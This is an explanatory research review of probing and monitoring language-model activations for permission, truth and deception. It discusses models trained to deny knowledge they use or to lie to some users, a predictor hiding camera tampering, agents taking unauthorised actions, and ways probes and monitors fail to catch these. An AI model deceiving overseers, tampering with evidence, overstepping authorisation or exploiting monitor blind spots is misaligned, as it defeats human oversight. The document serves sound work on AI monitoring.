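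A weakly relevant distinction affects the target, so ordinary training has a small incentive to keep it. The bottleneck objective favors neither keeping nor dropping a redundant distinction. The danger there comes from a preference for easy features, which the bottleneck principle does not explain. If a distinction is absent to begin with, the optimal representation cannot drop it.

The premise about monitors follows from the data processing inequality, which concerns exact information. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that decoder-only transformers almost surely lose no information about the prompt, so the argument as literally stated fails for most current language models.

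If we restate the argument in terms of usable information, the loss is real and often measurable. But the theorems about what the bottleneck drops concern mutual information, so they no longer prove the first premise. The premise about monitors is also weaker, because a later layer can make a feature readable again. The argument therefore gives a reason to test for each distinction, but we can't use it to predict the result.

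### Why a capable model might keep the distinction

The argument against this worry is that a network that predicts well must track whatever affects what it predicts. Refusals, lies and thefts affect what happens next, so a capable predictor should represent them even if nobody rewards it for doing so.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. One part of an AI system uses camera images and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might put a picture in front of the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could hardly forecast the video after the camera had stopped showing the room unless it had worked out that the camera had been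 tampered with.

This is a good argument for any fact that affects the predicted output, but it is weaker for other facts. For example, if a perfect replica replaces the diamond and nothing on camera ever depends on the swap, a predictor can treat the real and fake diamonds as the same state without losing accuracy. The argument is also weaker when a network learns only from reward, because the reward may depend on far fewer facts than a video or a page of text does.

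Most current agents start from pretrained language models, whose training target is about as broad as any, so the argument applies strongly to them. But pretraining may not make a model compute a judgment such as "this is unauthorised" if easier features predict almost as well, and later training on rewards may weaken what pretraining taught.

A model can also keep and use a fact that it will not report. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they had it. One wrote replies suited to a female user but, if asked, denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to expose the secrets was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model complete it, which does not involve reading activations.

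### Reading out the truth or what people would believe

Even if the predictor in the vault example represents the tampering, people still need a way to extract that information. Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The obvious approach is to add a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", and train it to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" in situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

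Two different reporters would perform perfectly in that training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when people need the reporter.

In the terms used for the permission bit, being true and looking true to a person are redundant distinctions for the reporter. The readout can go wrong even if the predictor has kept everything. If people make even occasional labelling mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they need to address the possibility that training finds the simulator, though they do not claim that it would.

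To test how often this happens, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded correct answers when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and a systematic error when Bob appeared. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

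The researchers trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice, where the model's answer is correct, and then applied them to prompts with Bob, where it is often wrong. A probe that tracks the truth would stay accurate on Bob's prompts, while one that tracks the answer the model is about to give would reproduce the model's wrong answers.

They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and reported the share of the performance gap that a probe recovered:

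(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

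The probes mostly behaved like direct translators, but this depended on the layer. Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's errors. The later layers still encoded the truth, since a final-layer probe trained on correct answers in Bob's own contexts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's.

Recovery was also better for more capable models, as expected from the argument from prediction, but it was sensitive to the wording of prompts. For Mistral 7B, the average share recovered across methods fell from 63% with a single prompt template to 41% with a mixture of templates.

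Fine-tuning rewarded truthful answers whenever Alice appeared, so training favored continuing to compute the truth. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe can transfer from trusted to untrusted contexts, but weak evidence that a network keeps a distinction that was never rewarded.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's contexts without using examples of them. They collected the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far each new case lay from it. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It did less well on datasets where Bob's answers were similar to Alice's, so it was probably responding to more than the change of name.

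Such a detector measures how unusual a case is, much like classifier-based detectors of unfamiliar images. It cannot distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. If the file-managing agent started handling a new type of file, its activations might look as unusual as they would during a theft.

### Probes without labels

Supervised probes need correct labels, and people cannot supply them for questions they cannot answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search as a way round this. The method takes a question and makes two versions of it, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no". It then looks for a probe p whose outputs behave like probabilities of being true, by minimising

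[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term encourages consistency, meaning that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The second encourages confidence, so that the probe cannot assign 50% to everything. The hope was that few features other than the truth would satisfy both.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both terms of the loss perfectly. For example, a probe could track whether a request arrived before noon by giving 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every morning request, and the reverse for every afternoon request. Both terms would then be zero, whatever the question was about. The theorem shows that such probes exist in principle, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express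 them.

Their experiments show that this often happens. In one, they gave Chinchilla, a language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Two simpler methods, which look for the main direction of variation or for two clusters, identified the added word instead. Many of the contrast-consistent probes also identified it, with 100% accuracy, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting weights.

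A more realistic version inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have been detecting something simpler, such as whether her verdict matched the last word of the prompt. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as always answering wrongly about companies, and almost half of the contrast-consistent probes reproduced her wrong answers on that topic.

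A supervised probe worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. The unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent. Permission might well be a less prominent feature, like the hard features in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, which controlled an output but explained little of the variance.

These methods did somewhat better on the quirky models. Contrast-consistent probes fitted to Alice's easy questions rarely switched to Bob's answers. The appeal of a method without labels is that it can be fitted to all the data, but doing so cut the share of the gap these probes recovered from 54% to 15%.

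### Deception probes on new kinds of input

Probes for deception face the same difficulty. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes on strategic deception that was not in their training data.

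In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes with standard training performed poorly on unfamiliar writing styles. Kumar then added more styles to the training data and retested two model sizes, for which the mean AUROC on styles still unseen was between 0.979 and 0.983. The models had already represented the distinction between honesty and deception, but the probes trained on narrow data failed to detect it in unfamiliar styles.

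Probes can also fail when input length changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes meant to detect misuse in users' inputs. Those trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, and training directly on long inputs cost over ten times as much for similar results.

The choice of training examples may affect a probe's performance more than anything else. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt used to produce the training examples. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, compared with 0.108 when a probe was matched to each type of deception in hindsight. "Deception" may cover several distinctions that a network represents in different ways.

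Good transfer can also mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history in a small model. The paper cautions that the probe may have learned the template that the lies shared. The test used only 12 facts per topic and one format for lying, so it can't show whether the probe detects lying or just the template.

*Legible Failures* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, though it concerns ordinary errors, not deception. Its probes detect when a model links the wrong items within a prompt. The researchers fitted each probe once and then froze it. Across six models, the probes beat the model's own confidence by an average of 0.100 when the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material changed. When two of these changed at once, the probes still did better in five of the six models.

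### A probe that reads the wrong one of two matching labels

Suppose a developer trains a permission monitor for the file-managing agent on data in which the owner always permits exactly the moves the task requires. One layer contains two activations, 3a and b, where a stands for the task and b for permission, each 1 or −1 as before. A linear probe fitted with the usual penalty on large weights weights each activation in proportion to its size, so the probe's score is a multiple of 9a + b.

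The probe makes no errors on the fitting data, but it fails when the owner's permission and the task's requirements conflict. When the owner refuses a required move, the probe scores it 9 − 1 = 8 and classifies it as permitted. When the owner permits a move that the task doesn't require, the probe scores it −8 and classifies it as refused. On a test set of only these conflicts, its AUROC for permission is exactly zero, even though b can be read directly from the layer.

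Jayabahu produced this failure in language models. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered every rival falsely. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always the same, so a probe fitted only on allies could be detecting either one.

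That probe's AUROC for the truth on rivals was 0.006 at the final layer. The prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth there, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. A new probe fitted on allies and rivals together reached 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. It had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement, but the truth was still readable.

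Testing a probe on more familiar data does not reveal the problem. In another model, two probes both scored perfectly on allies under one version of the prompt, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rivals.

Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which the average score of deception probes on unfamiliar domains fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning. Jayabahu shows that a score below chance does not prove that the models had stopped representing the truth, but does not show that matching labels caused the result.

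The secret bit appears in the prompt, so the successful probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which suggests that it was reading something the network had computed. However, both tasks reward the model for keeping and using the true bit, as the quirky models' training did, because the model needs the bit to reliably answer rivals falsely.

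### Authorised or unauthorised

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested the distinction in the running example. They wrote 24 types of agent task, such as exporting data or granting access, each in two versions that differ in a single fact. That fact, perhaps a line in a policy or a message from the owner, authorises a critical action in only one of the versions. The four open-weight models they tested still took the unauthorised action in 2% to 13% of episodes after reading the decisive fact.

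A linear probe on the model's activations, taken after it had finished reasoning and before it wrote the command, predicted imminent violations with an AUROC of 0.94. The comparison cases included the same action when it was authorised, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising risky actions. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 84–98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7–14% of authorised critical actions. Its AUROC was 0.81 on task types missing from its training data.

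In most of these violations, the distinction could be read from the network's activations just before the agent overstepped. That counts against the idea that agents exceed their scope because training has erased the distinction. It doesn't show that the activations contain information missing from the text, because monitors that read the text did about as well. A language model that read the agent's history and reasoning scored 0.022 higher than the probe. The tasks state the decisive fact in words, and the agent may have reached the conclusion in its reasoning just before the probe read the activations.

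Timing made a large difference. Right after the agent read the decisive fact, the probe could barely forecast whether the agent would later commit a violation (AUROC 0.58). That score is weak evidence about whether the agent already represented permission, since an agent can represent that permission was refused before anything has determined whether it will obey.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations for the same question under different permissions formed distinguishable clusters, mostly in a few middle and late layers. The clusters were not strictly linearly separable, so a linear probe on a badly chosen layer could miss a distinction that the network represents.

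### Hazards that a model represents and misses

A monitor may work even when the network behaves wrongly. In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues gave language models 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that physicians judged to need action. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

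The researchers then tried to use that information to improve answers by changing activations while the model ran. One method used a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts that a user can adjust. Another amplified hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder. Two closely related methods moved activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. The table gives results for the strongest settings, except for the concept method, where it gives the best setting the researchers found.

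| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push towards detected hazards, layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push towards detected hazards, layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

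Even the best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that a gap of 53 percentage points separates what the model represents internally from what it does.

That figure is too large. It is the probe's AUROC minus the share of hazards the model flagged, and these are different quantities. A fairer comparison holds the false alarm rate equal. Qwen wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless cases. At that rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.982 must catch at least 88% of hazards, compared with Qwen's 45%, so the gap is at least 43 points. Much of this gap may come from the keyword search used to score the answers. A refined search raised Qwen's measured detection rate to 73%.

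The probe's score of 0.982 may partly reflect who wrote the text. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that distinguished only between these sources would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The main text does not give the probe's score within each source, which would show how much of the 0.982 comes from detecting hazards. The probe already reached 0.954 at layer 3, as one might expect if surface features of the text were helping it.

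The failed interventions are also weaker evidence than they look. The sparse autoencoder was trained on only about 63,000 tokens and used 1,455 features per token, which is not very sparse. Its complete lack of effect may reflect a poor set of features. And since Qwen did flag many hazards, it must have used some information about them. The study does establish that being able to read a distinction from activations doesn't guarantee an easy way to make the model act on it.

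*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering activations did not correct factual errors in any of the seven models tested, though probes could detect the errors. But *Legible Failures* used a probe's output to guide the steering, and accuracy rose in all eight models.

### Telling the three failures apart

When a monitor fails or an agent ignores a refusal, there are at least three possible explanations. The layer may have lost the distinction. It may contain the distinction in a form that the monitor's probe doesn't detect in the new situation. Or the distinction may be present and readable, but the agent doesn't act on it.

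These three failures need different remedies. If a distinction has been lost, the monitor has to read another layer or the input, or the training has to change. If a probe does not generalise, it needs more varied examples. If the agent represents a refusal but disregards it, a monitor can still raise an alarm, and retraining the last layer may be enough to correct the behaviour.

To find out which failure has occurred, a developer can write pairs of requests set in the kind of situation where the failure appeared. The two requests in each pair differ only in permission, and everything else varies from pair to pair. The developer can then tell the explanations apart with three measurements on these pairs.

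| Failure | Existing probe | New probe fitted to the pairs | Does permission change the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost at this layer | Fails | Fails | No, unless it bypasses the layer |
| Probe does not generalise | Fails | Succeeds | Either |
| Readable but unused | Succeeds | Succeeds | No |

Fitting a new probe is the step developers most often skip. Without it, Jayabahu's score of 0.006 makes it look as if the distinction was lost. The developer should test the new probe on pairs it was not fitted to, and run the usual comparisons with an untrained network and with random labels.

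A probe's failure to detect a distinction is harder to interpret than a success, because some other decoder might succeed. If linear and nonlinear probes detect the distinction at one layer but fail at a later one with the same number of examples, it is reasonable to call the distinction lost for practical purposes at the later layer. If they fail at every layer, the network may never have computed the distinction, or there may be too few examples.

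When the action does not change with permission, an intervention can show whether permission still affects the score. In the earlier example, where the agent moves the file if 3a + b is positive, refusing permission for a required move lowers the score without changing the action. Pushing b from −1 to −4 brings the score to −1, and the agent leaves the file alone. If the weight on b were zero, no push would have any effect. Jayabahu pushed the activations of the model that lied to every rival along the direction the successful probe used to detect the truth, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

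All of this requires cases where somebody knows the right label. Such cases are easy to produce for permission, since a developer can write the refusals. For deception, Jayabahu notes that someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught may have no labelled examples. For questions beyond what people can check, nobody has the labels for the decisive cases, and Christiano and colleagues wanted the network to supply them.
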